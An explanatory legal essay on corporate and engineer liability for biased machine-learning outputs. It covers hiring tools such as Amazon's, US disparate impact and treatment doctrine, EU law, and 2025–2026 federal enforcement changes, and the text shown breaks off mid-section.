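# Liability of companies and engineers for stereotyped outputs of machine learning systems

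## What a stereotyped output is and how it becomes a liability

A machine learning system finds patterns in past data and applies them to new cases. Its output, which can be a decision, score, text or image, is stereotyped when it treats or depicts a person according to a generalisation about a group. Employers, lenders and landlords use such systems to sort applicants, and many other companies use them to produce text and pictures. Legal risk arises mainly when the generalisation concerns a protected characteristic, such as race, sex, age or disability, because the law forbids discrimination based on these traits.

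The best-known example is a recruiting tool built at Amazon. Dastin (2018), in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, reported on it for Reuters, drawing on the accounts of five people familiar with the project. From 2014 a team at the company built software that read CVs and gave each candidate one to five stars. The team made 500 models, each for a particular job function and location, and trained them on some 50,000 terms from CVs sent to Amazon over ten years, mostly by men. By 2015 the company had noticed that the scores for software developers and other technical posts were not gender-neutral. The models marked down graduates of two women's colleges and CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". They gave little weight to the programming skills that most applicants listed, and favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured",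 which were more common on male engineers' CVs.

Amazon's engineers made the tool neutral to the terms they had found, but Dastin's sources said the models could still sort candidates in some other discriminatory way. The tool also recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, with results close to random. Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017. The company said its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates", but did not dispute that they had looked at the recommendations.

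A model of this kind can learn to score women lower without anyone writing a rule against them. It receives examples, each with inputs (the words of a CV) and a label (the outcome to predict, such as whether the employer hired the person). Training adjusts the weight on each input until the predictions fit the labels. Suppose an employer has the CVs of 1,000 applicants and hired 100 of them. The word "women's" appears in 40 of the CVs, and the employer hired only one of those 40 applicants. The hiring rate is 2.5% with the word and about 10% without it. A negative weight on the word therefore improves the fit, and it lowers the score of the next applicant whose CV mentions captaining a women's chess club.

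The same arithmetic would put a negative weight on a word that really did indicate a weak candidate. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan argue in the *Introduction* to their textbook on fairness and machine learning that a learning algorithm has no general way to distinguish knowledge, such as the link between smoking and cancer, from stereotypes, such as the idea that girls like pink. This is because the difference depends on social norms and moral judgements that are not in the data.

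### Three routes to a learned stereotype

Sometimes the records contain too few members of a group. In *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, Barocas and Selbst (2015) told the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the US agency for workplace discrimination, that this can happen because an employer turned such people away in the past or never thought to recruit among them. In their example, a few older employees excel at a job but have different credentials from the many younger ones who also excel, so the model learns to value the younger group's credentials and misses good older applicants. Overall accuracy can conceal the problem. A model that errs on 3% of a majority making up 95% of applicants, and on 43% of everyone else, has an overall error rate of only 5%.

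More data does not help when the labels reflect prejudice. If managers have underrated disabled staff who performed as well as their colleagues, a model that learns from those ratings will predict that disabled applicants perform worse, and it will look accurate when tested against the same ratings. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2020) describes a British medical school that, in the 1980s, used a program to select students based on its earlier admissions. The staff who made those admissions had been biased against women and people with an immigrant background, and the program reproduced their bias.

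Objective labels are hard to find. The number of sales an employee closes may be a more objective label than a manager's opinion, but it can still reflect any prejudices customers have about whom they buy from. In the Amazon case, Dastin's sources did not say what the models counted as a good candidate, so it is hard to tell how much of the fault lay in the labels and how much in the shortage of women's CVs. Goodman, in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, a commentary for the American Civil Liberties Union, argued that a tool that picks CVs resembling those in its training data is almost certain to reproduce the existing workforce.

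Deleting the protected characteristic from the data mostly fails as a remedy, because other inputs, called proxies, still carry information about it. A postcode can indicate ethnicity, and a graduation year can indicate age. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) gives the example of a credit model that maximises overall profit while refusing creditworthy minority applicants, because its training data encode historical redlining, the practice of denying loans to minority neighbourhoods.

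Deleting the proxies as well would often discard useful information. The age at which someone started programming correlates with gender, but it also helps predict how well they program. Barocas and Selbst describe Evolv, a company that built software to predict how soon employees would quit. The distance between home and work was one of the best predictors, but Evolv dropped it because it knew that residential segregation ties this distance to race. Other companies kept using it. Barocas and Selbst point out that there is no obvious threshold at which a correlation with race becomes worrying, or at which an input becomes relevant enough to keep anyway.

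Large language models, which many employers now use to screen applications, can infer sex and ethnicity from very slight proxies. For *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), Tan, Khoo and colleagues wrote 100 CVs without names for real job advertisements in Singapore, then made 4,000 variants by adding a few lines on languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of one sex and one of four ethnic groups. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the language models they tested scored between 0.925 and 0.997 at identifying ethnicity from these lines, and between 0.911 and 0.980 at identifying gender. Across 18 models, the hiring judgements favoured CVs with markers of Chinese and Caucasian men, although the qualifications were identical. Asking a model to explain its choice did not reliably narrow the gaps and in some settings widened them.

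These markers were deliberately stereotypical, so ordinary CVs may reveal less about ethnicity. *Beyond the Name* (2026) raises two further doubts. First, Tan and colleagues removed the types of marker one after another and always left languages until last, so their test shows that languages are enough to reveal ethnicity but not what the other markers would reveal alone. Second, some apparent preferences in such tests may be artefacts, for example if a model picks whichever CV is more complete. The second doubt applies to Tan and colleagues' head-to-head comparisons, where the neutral CV lacked the extra section. It is a weaker explanation of the differences between ethnic groups, because every group's CVs had the section.

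A company also cannot assume it knows which group a model will favour. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested fourteen language models on pairs of profiles for real US entry-level jobs. The profiles in each pair were identical except for a distinctively Black or distinctively white name, and the models were asked for a yes or no to a phone interview. With about 24,000 pairs per model, the yes rate for GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, was 2.12 percentage points higher for white names. The thirteen later models showed either no significant gap or a gap in favour of Black names, of up to 3.01 points. On gender, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while most later models favoured women, one of them by 5.80 points.

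Gao and colleagues think that developers' efforts to correct the older bias overshot and have since become more precise. This is plausible, but the early end of the trend is based on a single model, and the result is hard to reconcile with the Singapore findings. Perhaps developers have corrected for conspicuous signals such as names but not for subtler ones, though neither experiment tests that. A company that tests only for the traditional stereotype can miss a gap in the other direction, and the rejected men or white applicants may have claims as well.

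### Decisions about people and depictions of people

All the examples so far concern allocative decisions, which give or withhold something such as a job, a loan or a flat. Discrimination law developed around such decisions. In the United States, separate statutes cover employment, credit and housing, and lawyers distinguish disparate treatment (treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic) from disparate impact (unjustified harm to a protected group from a rule that is neutral on its face). The European terms, direct and indirect discrimination, mean roughly the same. In *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI*, Zollo, Rajaneesh and colleagues (2024) see no special difficulty when a language model makes an allocative decision. If it chooses which applicants get an interview, the existing doctrines apply as they would to any other selection method.

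Other stereotyped outputs are depictions of people. Turkish pronouns do not mark gender, so a program translating a Turkish sentence about a doctor or a nurse into English has to choose "he" or "she". Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan report that, across dozens of occupations, the choice is almost perfectly predicted by the share of women in the occupation combined with a general tendency to default to the male pronoun. The stereotype is easy to see in these translations, but nobody has lost a job because of it.

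Researchers call the damage in such cases representational harm. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) defines this as the further entrenchment of a harmful social hierarchy. It defines stereotyping as language that presents members of a group as sharing a trait that sets them apart from outsiders, and that treats this trait as a mark of genuine membership. Flattering language can meet this definition, as the myth of the "model minority" does, so a company that filters its system's text only for insults will miss many stereotypes.

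It is hard to base a discrimination claim on harm of this kind, because the claimant normally has to show that they fared worse than someone else did or would have. *Epistemic Subordination* (2026) argues that generated content offers no neutral baseline for that comparison, and that intent, causation and disparate impact are all hard to apply to it. That seems right for a picture or story that plays no part in a decision. On discrimination, companies that publish such depictions therefore have more to fear from customers and the press than from a claim under an employment or housing statute.

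The two are not always easy to separate. *Aspirational Affordances of AI* (2025) mentions a system that misclassifies female computer scientists as teachers. This reinforces a stereotype about who does technical work, and it also shuts women out of a university's hiring if the university relies on the classifications to find candidates. Similarly, a summary of a CV affects hiring only once a recruiter uses it to decide whom to call. The legal risk depends on what people do with the output, which the engineers who built the system may not know.

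### When the generalisation is true

Tomasik's *A few possible definitions of "discrimination"* distinguishes stereotypes that mislead because they are false even on average from those that are true on average but applied too aggressively. Companies often defend a model by saying it is accurate, which is a good answer to a complaint about the first kind of stereotype but a poor answer to a complaint about the second.

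Suppose that 30% of employees with long commutes quit within a year, compared with 20% of those who live nearby. The generalisation is true, but a rule that rejects everyone with a long commute turns away seven people who would have stayed for every three who would have left. If the distant neighbourhoods are mostly Black, those seven are mostly Black too. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (Cen and Raghavan, 2022) traces the problem to developers building and evaluating models by average performance, which does not guarantee accuracy for any particular person. Sometimes the model lacks a relevant fact. For example, an admissions rule based only on an applicant's degree subject and grades omits the years of work experience that would have changed the decision.

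Cen and Raghavan add that software makes such errors worse by repeating them. One employer may not share another's prejudice against a CV, but a popular hiring algorithm that underrates an applicant can lead every employer that uses it to reject them.

A decision can be discriminatory even if the trait it relies on is relevant to the business. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* entry describes a restaurant owner who refuses to hire staff of a certain race because the customers are racist and would go elsewhere. Race affects the owner's profits here, but the refusal still seems discriminatory. Barocas and Selbst divide the hard cases into models that are "not good enough" and models that are "too good", meaning accurate because the world is already unequal. They thought existing US doctrine could deal with the inaccurate models more easily, and I see no reason to expect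 accuracy to eliminate the other cases.

Many generalisations are lawful. Landlords may refuse pets because pets on average damage flats, even if a particular dog is well behaved. *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (2024) stresses that UK discrimination law imposes duties only on certain people and organisations, and that researchers often call a system discriminatory without establishing that it breaks the law. A measured disparity is therefore a reason to investigate, though a court might not find it discriminatory.

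### Who is exposed, and to what

The vendor, which many statutes call the "developer", is the company that builds or sells the system. The deployer is the company that uses it on people, such as an employer, lender or landlord. Amazon was both. More often they are separate firms, and only the vendor knows how it trained the model, while only the deployer knows who applied and what happened to them. US civil rights law has traditionally focused on the deployer because it makes the decision, although Zollo and colleagues noted in 2024 that courts were beginning to consider developers as well.

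Either company can owe damages to the people harmed and face penalties from a regulator. A court can also order changes, such as requiring a deployer to stop using a tool or a vendor to alter it. For a vendor with one main product, such an order may cost more than the damages. Both companies can also suffer commercially, because deployers can cancel contracts with a vendor whose product has become an embarrassment, and good applicants can avoid an employer they believe is biased.

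Engineers choose the labels, inputs and tests, so much of the evidence lies in their work. They usually risk discipline, dismissal or a damaged professional reputation, and some laws also allow legal claims against them personally. Individual blame is often hard to assign. Barocas and Selbst observed that this sort of discrimination almost always emerges from the process as a whole, without any programmer choosing it, which makes the source hard to find and to explain to a court.

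Many stereotyped decisions never lead to a claim, because the person affected has no way of noticing. Zuiderveen Borgesius points out that someone who is refused a loan on a bank's website cannot see how it treated other applicants. Critics of hiring software told Dastin that candidates might never learn that an employer had used it. Amazon found the fault in its hiring software in 2015, but the public heard about it three years later, from people who knew the project and spoke anonymously.

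## Which discrimination claims a stereotyped decision can support

A rejected applicant who finds out how an employer's software scored them still needs a legal claim that fits the facts. That claim can be disparate treatment or disparate impact in the United States, and direct or indirect discrimination in Europe.

An employer hiring accountants receives CVs from 1,000 women and 1,000 men and screens them with a model trained on its past hiring decisions. The model does not receive the applicants' sex. It has learned to mark down applicants with career gaps of more than a year, so it passes 40% of applicants without such a gap and 10% of those with one. Such gaps appear in the CVs of 400 women, often because they left work to raise children, and 100 men. The model therefore passes 280 women (28%) and 370 men (37%).

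### A true average applied to one person

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main US statute on employment discrimination, prohibits discrimination against "any individual" because of that individual's race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Separate statutes cover age and disability. To prove disparate treatment, a claimant must show that the employer treated them worse than it treated or would have treated someone else, and that it did so because of the protected characteristic. The claimant does not have to prove hostility, so an employer can lose even if it sincerely believed that it was following good statistics.

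In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the Department had made its 2,000 female employees pay 14.84% more into the pension fund than comparable men, because mortality tables and its own experience showed that women live longer on average and so draw more pension. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted that women live longer on average but still held the higher charge unlawful, because Title VII of the Civil Rights Act protects individuals. Many of the women would die younger than the average man, so they would take home less pay during their working years and get no extra pension in return.

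The Department argued that it had based contributions on longevity, not sex. The Court answered that longevity depends on many things, and the Department had considered only sex. The Court also rejected the argument that women as a class would get their extra contributions back in benefits, because Title VII has no defence based on what a group costs.

Chief Justice Burger, in a partial dissent that Justice Rehnquist joined, thought pensions were a special case. He reasoned that an employer may not refuse women heavy work because most women are less strong than men, since each applicant can prove she is strong enough, but nobody can prove in advance when she will die. A vendor might make the same argument for a model that predicts who will quit, since an applicant can't prove that in an interview either. The argument would be hard to make under the majority's view that an employer may not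 use sex to predict an individual's risks or performance.

Suppose the vendor had given the CV screener each applicant's sex, and the model had correctly learned that the women this employer hired left sooner than the men. Deducting points from every woman's score would repeat the pension fund's mistake, and the model's accuracy would be no defence.

The gap penalty is harder to challenge this way, because the screener treats a man with a two-year gap the same as a woman with one. It would be easier to challenge if the penalty differed by sex. Friedman (2007) traces the "sex-plus" doctrine to *Phillips v. Martin Marietta* (1971), in which an employer refused applications from women with pre-school children but accepted them from men with children that age. The Supreme Court held that an employer may not do this without a business justification. A model can learn a similar rule without anyone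 noticing, for example that a gap matters more on a CV that also mentions a women's college.

### Penalising someone for defying a stereotype

*Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins* (1989) concerned beliefs about how women ought to behave. Ann Hopkins, a successful project manager at the accounting firm, failed to make partner. Of the 32 partners who sent in evaluations, eight opposed her, three wanted to wait and eight felt they could not judge, according to the trial court's judgment, *Hopkins v. Price Waterhouse* (D.D.C. 1985). Both supporters and opponents found her sometimes too aggressive and too harsh with staff. *The Federal Lawyer* (2011) quotes the most famous comment, that she needed "a course at charm school".

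In the Supreme Court's leading opinion, the justices treated this as sex discrimination. They reasoned that a firm that needs aggressive partners but objects to aggression in women leaves a woman out of a job whether or not she is aggressive. The law firm Sanford Heisler quotes the passage in *Gender Bias in Performance Reviews* (2017).

Herz, in the *Yale Law Journal*, contrasts Hopkins with Isabell Slack, whose supervisor assumed that she was good at domestic work because she was a Black woman. Slack's employer ignored what she was like as an individual, whereas Hopkins's employer looked closely at her traits and disliked them.

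The CV screener resembles Slack's supervisor because it predicts that anyone with a gap will be a worse accountant. It could also come to resemble Hopkins's partners. If the managers in the training data forgave mothers' gaps but found fathers' gaps odd, the model could learn to penalise men more, and a rejected father could complain that it had penalised him for not living as men supposedly do. It is uncertain how far the rule reaches beyond such cases. According to *Soul of A Woman* (2013), neither courts nor scholars had ever clearly set out its limits.

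The partners who assessed Hopkins also had lawful reasons for doubting her, and a decision by a model with hundreds of inputs will nearly always rest partly on lawful factors too. The Supreme Court held that once a claimant proved that sex was a motivating factor, the employer could avoid liability only by proving that it would have made the same decision anyway. Since Congress changed the law in 1991, that proof no longer avoids liability. It protects the employer from damages and an order to hire the claimant, but a court can still declare the practice unlawful, forbid it and award legal fees. An employer therefore has only a partial defense if it proves that an applicant's other scores would have led to rejection anyway.

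### Whether a model can act "because of" sex

It is easy to tell which discrimination claim applies when a person wrote the discriminatory rule into the software. iTutorGroup hired tutors in the United States to teach English online to students in China. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) alleged that the company had programmed its application software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. HR Dive reported that one applicant, after an immediate rejection, tested the software by applying again about a day later with a more recent date of birth and otherwise identical details, and that the company offered her an interview.

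The company denied the allegations but settled. The EEOC (2023) announced that the company would pay $365,000, to be divided among more than 200 applicants it had rejected for their age. The settlement also barred it from asking applicants for their birth dates and required at least five years of monitoring. No court ruled on the claim, but the legal theory was not new, because somebody chose the cut-offs and the software applied them, as a clerk with written instructions might have done.

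A model can learn a proxy for a protected trait without anyone choosing it. Amazon's recruiting tool marked down résumés containing the word "women's", although no engineer had programmed it to. Whether a US court would call this disparate treatment depends on how it interprets "because of" in Title VII.

If "because of sex" is about causes, the claimant has to show that a different sex would have produced a different outcome. The iTutorGroup applicant ran this kind of test with her date of birth, and researchers do the same when they give a model two CVs that differ only in the name. If the phrase is about motives, somebody must have meant to sort people by sex, and a set of learned weights has no motives. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court combined the two ideas by describing an employer that intentionally relies on an employee's sex as one whose choice would have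 changed if the employee's sex had been different. Both descriptions usually fit a human manager, but changing a person's sex can change a learned model's output even when nobody intended to rely on sex.

*Manhart* helps claimants a little, because the Department was held liable even though it bore women no ill will. But the Department had decided to charge women more. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) assumes that disparate treatment requires discriminatory intent, and a claimant whose only evidence is a learned proxy should expect the defendant to argue the same.

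A claimant who must prove intent can look for it in the people who build or use the model. Zuiderveen Borgesius gives the example of a firm that selects by postcode because it wants to exclude an ethnic group. If managers discover that a CV screener rejects mothers and keep it for that reason, they also intend the result. The claim is much weaker if they know about the effect but keep the screener because it saves time.

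A woman has no claim over the gap penalty itself, even under the reading based on causes, because her score would be the same if her sex were different and the gap remained.

*Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) proposes a test for direct discrimination. The model must contain a criterion that is inextricably linked to a protected characteristic ("proxy capacity"), and it must apply that criterion in a way that leaves someone worse off ("proxy use"). The precedent is *Dekker*, in which the EU's Court of Justice treated a decision based on pregnancy as sex discrimination.

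A career gap lacks proxy capacity because men have gaps too, but a gap that the CV labels "maternity leave" probably has it. A language model that reads the whole CV can base its score on the label as easily as on the dates, so an employer needs to find out which affects the score. Several criteria may also have proxy capacity jointly when none has it alone, which is likely to be common in machine learning and hard to prove.

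### The three steps of disparate impact

A claimant who cannot prove why the model penalises gaps can attack the effects of the penalty. This kind of claim goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company required a high-school diploma or a pass in a general intelligence test, neither of which had much to do with performance in the jobs, and both of which kept out Black workers disproportionately. The Supreme Court held that this could break the law even without any intent to discriminate, and Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991. The law firm Constangy, in *DOJ says EEOC's disparate impact standards are unconstitutional*, summarises the test and who has to prove what:

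1. The claimant must prove that an identifiable practice of the employer's has caused a disparity between groups, for example between men and women.
2. The employer must then prove that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by proving that it refuses to adopt an alternative that would reduce the disparity. The alternative has to serve the employer's needs too.

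In the example, the selection rates of 28% and 37% support step one of the women's claim, but the women must also show what caused the difference. *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989) concerned an Alaskan salmon cannery where most cannery workers were non-white and most of the other staff were white. The Supreme Court refused to find a violation from those percentages alone, and required the claimants to identify the practice that produced them. Here the women can identify the gap penalty, which accounts for the whole difference because the model passes 40% of each sex among applicants without a gap.

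Most real models are hard to separate into parts. *Epistemic Subordination* argues that a disparate impact claim needs a criterion that a court can isolate and strike down, such as a diploma requirement, whereas a generative model's output comes from its entire architecture. This seems too pessimistic about hiring. Under the 1991 statute, a claimant who shows that the elements of a decision process cannot be separated for analysis may challenge the process as one practice. An employer can adopt or drop a screening model as a single practice, and *Mobley v. Workday*, a suit against a vendor of hiring software, challenges screening tools as a whole.

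At step two, the employer must show why employment gaps matter to the job. *Wards Cove* had required the claimant to disprove the business justification, but Congress reversed that in 1991, so an employer without evidence now loses. Showing that the model agrees with past hiring decisions is not enough, because the model learned to copy them. Evidence that accountants with a gap made more errors in their first year would be much stronger.

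If the employer has such evidence, the women might respond at step three by proposing a version of the model that ignores gaps and tests current knowledge of accounting rules. If that version predicts errors equally well, costs no more and passes men and women at closer rates, the employer has to adopt it or lose the case.

### Direct and indirect discrimination in Europe

European law draws a similar distinction but is more favorable to claimants. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* points out that direct discrimination requires no moral wrongdoing, so it covers more cases than disparate treatment does.

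The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) applied these rules to a stereotype about Roma in *CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria* (2015). In Gizdova mahala, a mainly Roma district of the Bulgarian town of Dupnitsa, an electricity company had mounted the meters on pylons six to seven metres up, where customers could hardly read them. In other districts it placed them below two metres. The company said it had done this because of tampering and illegal connections. Anelia Nikolova, a shopkeeper in the district who is not Roma, complained. The CJEU held that the law protects her too, because she suffered from treatment based on her neighbours' ethnicity. By the same logic, a lender whose model gives lower scores to applicants from a Roma district could face claims from every resident it rejects.

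The CJEU left the decision to the Bulgarian court, but listed facts that could raise a presumption of direct discrimination. The company mounted meters high up only in districts known to be mainly Roma. In other proceedings it had reportedly said that Roma committed most of the tampering, which suggested ethnic stereotypes. It had offered no evidence of the tampering, calling it "common knowledge". For nearly 25 years it had treated every resident as a possible culprit. Once such facts raise the presumption, the company must prove that ethnicity played no part.

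The judgment covers measures "introduced and/or maintained" for reasons related to ethnic origin. A company that never intended its model to use a proxy may therefore have to explain why it kept the proxy after finding it. National courts must also ensure that a defendant's refusal to disclose information does not defeat the claim, which should limit a company's ability to defend itself by keeping its model secret.

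Even if the company had no ethnic motive, placing the meters high would be indirect discrimination unless it could justify the practice. The CJEU accepted that preventing fraud was a legitimate aim and that high meters probably served it. But the company had to prove that the problem was real and current, and that no less restrictive measure would work. The Bulgarian equality commission had noted that other distributors had gone back to installing meters at normal height. Even if the Bulgarian court found no alternative, it also had to weigh the harm to residents against the benefit, and the CJEU indicated that the practice would probably fail this test. The Open Society Justice Initiative reports in *Nikolova v. CEZ Electricity* that the company agreed to lower the meters before the final judgment.

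Unlike the US test, the European test weighs the harm a practice causes. If the employer in the example proves that gaps predict errors and nobody can suggest a better method, the women lose in the United States. In Europe they could still argue that rejecting 90% of people who took time out, many of them mothers, does too much harm to be justified by slightly fewer errors. Zuiderveen Borgesius notes that whether a justification succeeds depends on all the circumstances, so it is hard for companies to know beforehand whether a practice is lawful.

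### The constitutional attack of June 2026

In the United States, the executive branch now wants to confine disparate impact much more tightly. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's office for legal advice to the executive published an opinion that the EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, had requested. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) concludes that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional. The main target is the Uniform Guidelines of 1978, under which a selection procedure with an adverse impact is discriminatory unless the employer has validated it, normally with a study linking it to job performance. The argument runs as follows:

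1. The Constitution guarantees equal treatment by the government and does not guarantee equal results.
2. The government may not discriminate by race, and it may not compel or encourage private employers to do so either.
3. Nearly every job requirement disadvantages some group, so employers who are liable for effects alone will watch the racial results of their hiring and adjust their decisions to change them. The Office's chief example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which a city threw out a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better on it.
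4. Adjusting decisions to change the racial balance is itself intentional discrimination, even if the new rule looks neutral. Liability for effects alone therefore leads the government to do indirectly what it may not do directly.
5. The Supreme Court has already set limits. It demanded safeguards when it accepted disparate-impact claims in housing in 2015. In *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), a voting rights case, it read a statute about discriminatory results as imposing liability only when the circumstances strongly suggest intentional discrimination.
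6. If a statute can bear a reading that avoids a constitutional conflict, that reading is the right one. Title VII can, if courts treat disparate impact as a way to "smoke out" hidden intent.

The Office derives three limits from this, one for each dispute in the existing test. The employer need only show that the practice is a rational or helpful way to serve a valid purpose, and the Office presumes that aptitude tests, background checks and similar procedures are job-related. The claimant must allege specific facts about causation from the outset and prove them later. The claimant must also prove that an alternative is equally effective, with cost taken into account, and loses if its equal effectiveness is reasonably debatable.

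The women in the example would almost certainly lose under these rules. Recent experience is plausibly relevant to accounting, so the employer would need no study of errors, and its experts could probably cast doubt on the rival model's accuracy. An older applicant could have a better chance, because the Office expressly does not address age discrimination. The Office also says that white and male applicants have the same right to bring these claims as anyone else, so they could challenge models that favour women or Black applicants.

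### Replies to the opinion

The National Women's Law Center, in *The Office of Legal Counsel's Opinion on the "Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability"*, denies that anyone is liable for effects alone, since an employer can always defend a practice as job-related. The Office of Legal Counsel anticipates this by calling the EEOC's approach a "qualified" mandate for proportional results. It counts 34 items that the guidelines treat as essential documentation for one type of validation study, and argues that this burden pushes employers to seek proportional results instead of validating their practices. The disagreement is thus partly about how employers behave, and the Office relies there on *Ricci* and the views of judges and scholars, without figures on how often employers respond this way.

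The proposed limits also fit poorly with the statute. Congress put the burden of proving job-relatedness on employers in 1991, and presuming that selection procedures are job-related would shift much of that burden back to plaintiffs. *Griggs* also weighs against the limits, because the Supreme Court found liability there despite a finding of no intent. The Office replies that Duke Power had segregated its jobs by race and introduced a new test on the day Title VII took effect, so intent was a serious possibility. That may well be true, but the Court based its reasoning on the consequences of the tests. The Office's strongest support is *Callais*, a voting case that the Supreme Court may or may not extend to employment.

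The Justice Department's opinion neither amends Title VII nor binds courts, as Sullivan & Cromwell notes in *DOJ Issues Opinion on Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026), and Epstein Becker Green (2026) adds that no court had yet addressed its reading of the statute. The EEOC will stop bringing disparate-impact cases, but employees can still sue, and so can many state agencies under their own laws. The department was therefore too reassuring when it announced that businesses could use aptitude tests and background checks "without fear of violating Title VII" merely because results differ between groups.

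A supporter of the opinion writing at The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) expects the EEOC to sue firms that made race-conscious decisions to avoid disparate-impact suits, which would force judges to decide the constitutional question. Lawyers and scholars interviewed for Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) see the opinion as groundwork for asking the Supreme Court to revisit *Griggs*. Overruling *Griggs* would not be enough to end disparate-impact liability, because the Court would also have to narrow or strike down the 1991 statute. Stefanie Camfield, a lawyer who advises employers, told the same outlet that many of the decisions companies make now are unlikely to reach litigation before President Trump leaves office.

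## Which rules apply in which place

The rules for a system depend on where the affected people live or would work, what the system helps to decide, and who can bring a case. Where the company has its head office matters much less. Suppose the employer with the CV screener has its head office in Austin and hires accountants there and in Chicago, Newark, Denver and Madrid. The gap between men's and women's pass rates is nine percentage points in every city, but the employer faces different rules in each.

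Most US discrimination statutes cover one sector, so which statute applies depends on the kind of decision. Title VII covers jobs, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers loans, and the Fair Housing Act covers housing and mortgages. Enforcement also depends on who can sue. A duty that only a state attorney general can enforce may go unenforced for years, while a private right to sue gives every rejected applicant a reason to act.

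### The federal withdrawal

On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281. It adopts a policy of eliminating disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible" and directs federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing it. The order did not change any statute. American Banker's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* points out that neither a president nor an agency can repeal a law that Congress passed.

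The withdrawal has gone furthest in lending. On 22 April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, issued a rule stating that the Act does not authorise disparate-impact liability. According to Bradley Arant Boult Cummings' *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized*, the rule also narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit. PRIA (2026), a service that tracks federal rules, gives the effective date as 21 July 2026.

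Some courts had accepted disparate-impact claims under the Act, and courts do not have to adopt an agency's reading of a statute. But the Act protects lenders that follow a CFPB rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes the rule down. A private disparate-impact claim over a car loan or a credit card is therefore weak for now. A claim over a mortgage is stronger because the Fair Housing Act also applies and allows disparate-impact claims.

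The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer-protection agency, followed on 7 August 2026. Husch Blackwell's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and "Unfair Discrimination" Enforcement* discusses the announcement alongside similar moves by the housing and justice departments. Since 2022 the FTC had accused several car dealers of "unfair discrimination" under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. The FTC's *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims* now rejects that theory. It argues mainly that Section 5 names no sector or protected groups and has no test for when a disparity is justified, whereas every real discrimination statute has all of these.

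That objection is serious because the dealers settled, so no court ruled on the theory, and the one court to consider a similar theory, in a case against the CFPB, rejected it. The FTC's position on credit is more debatable because, as the FTC acknowledges, some courts have disagreed with it. The FTC relies partly on a second Justice Department opinion of June 2026, which interprets the credit statute as covering only intentional discrimination. The FTC will continue to bring disparate-treatment claims against lenders. Its statement is not binding and does not change state law.

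In employment, the EEOC plans to repeal its part of the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on validating selection methods. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. The National Law Review reported that the agency's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, but that the EEOC had not yet issued the rule. Constangy's *The Big Ten* lists a separate proposal to drop the accompanying record-keeping requirements. An employer should check whether either rule is final before changing its practice.

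Repealing the guidelines would remove a familiar benchmark, but the duty to justify a disparity comes from Title VII itself. The EEOC has also said that repeal would not affect how other agencies apply them. A rejected applicant must still file a charge with the EEOC before suing, and the agency can close the charge and issue a letter permitting a lawsuit.

In a disparate-impact case under Title VII, the court can award back pay and legal fees and order the employer to change its practice. A claimant who proves intentional discrimination can also recover compensatory and punitive damages, which Title VII caps at $300,000 per person for the largest employers.

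### What the FTC did to Rite Aid

The FTC's December 2023 action against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid shows how the agency treated biased software before the change. From 2012 to 2020, Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of shops to spot people it had earlier suspected of theft or other trouble. When the software reported a match, staff followed customers, searched them, told them to leave or called the police.

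According to the FTC's complaint, Rite Aid had not tested the software's accuracy before using it, and many of the stored pictures were of poor quality. False matches were more likely in shops in areas where Black or Asian residents were the largest group than in areas where white residents were. The settlement banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years and required it to delete the images it had collected and any models built from them.

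The FTC based the case on Rite Aid's failure to take reasonable steps to prevent harm to its customers. That reasoning mostly still applies after the 2026 statement. A false accusation of theft injures a customer of any race, and using untested software that produces many of them could still be an unfair practice. Companies that deploy such software therefore still have a legal reason to test its accuracy, even though the FTC would now be unlikely to treat the difference between neighbourhoods as a wrong in itself.

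### How Massachusetts used existing law against a lender

State attorneys general can bring cases that the federal agencies have given up. In July 2025, Massachusetts Attorney General Andrea Campbell announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student-loan company that used a model to decide who could borrow and on what terms.

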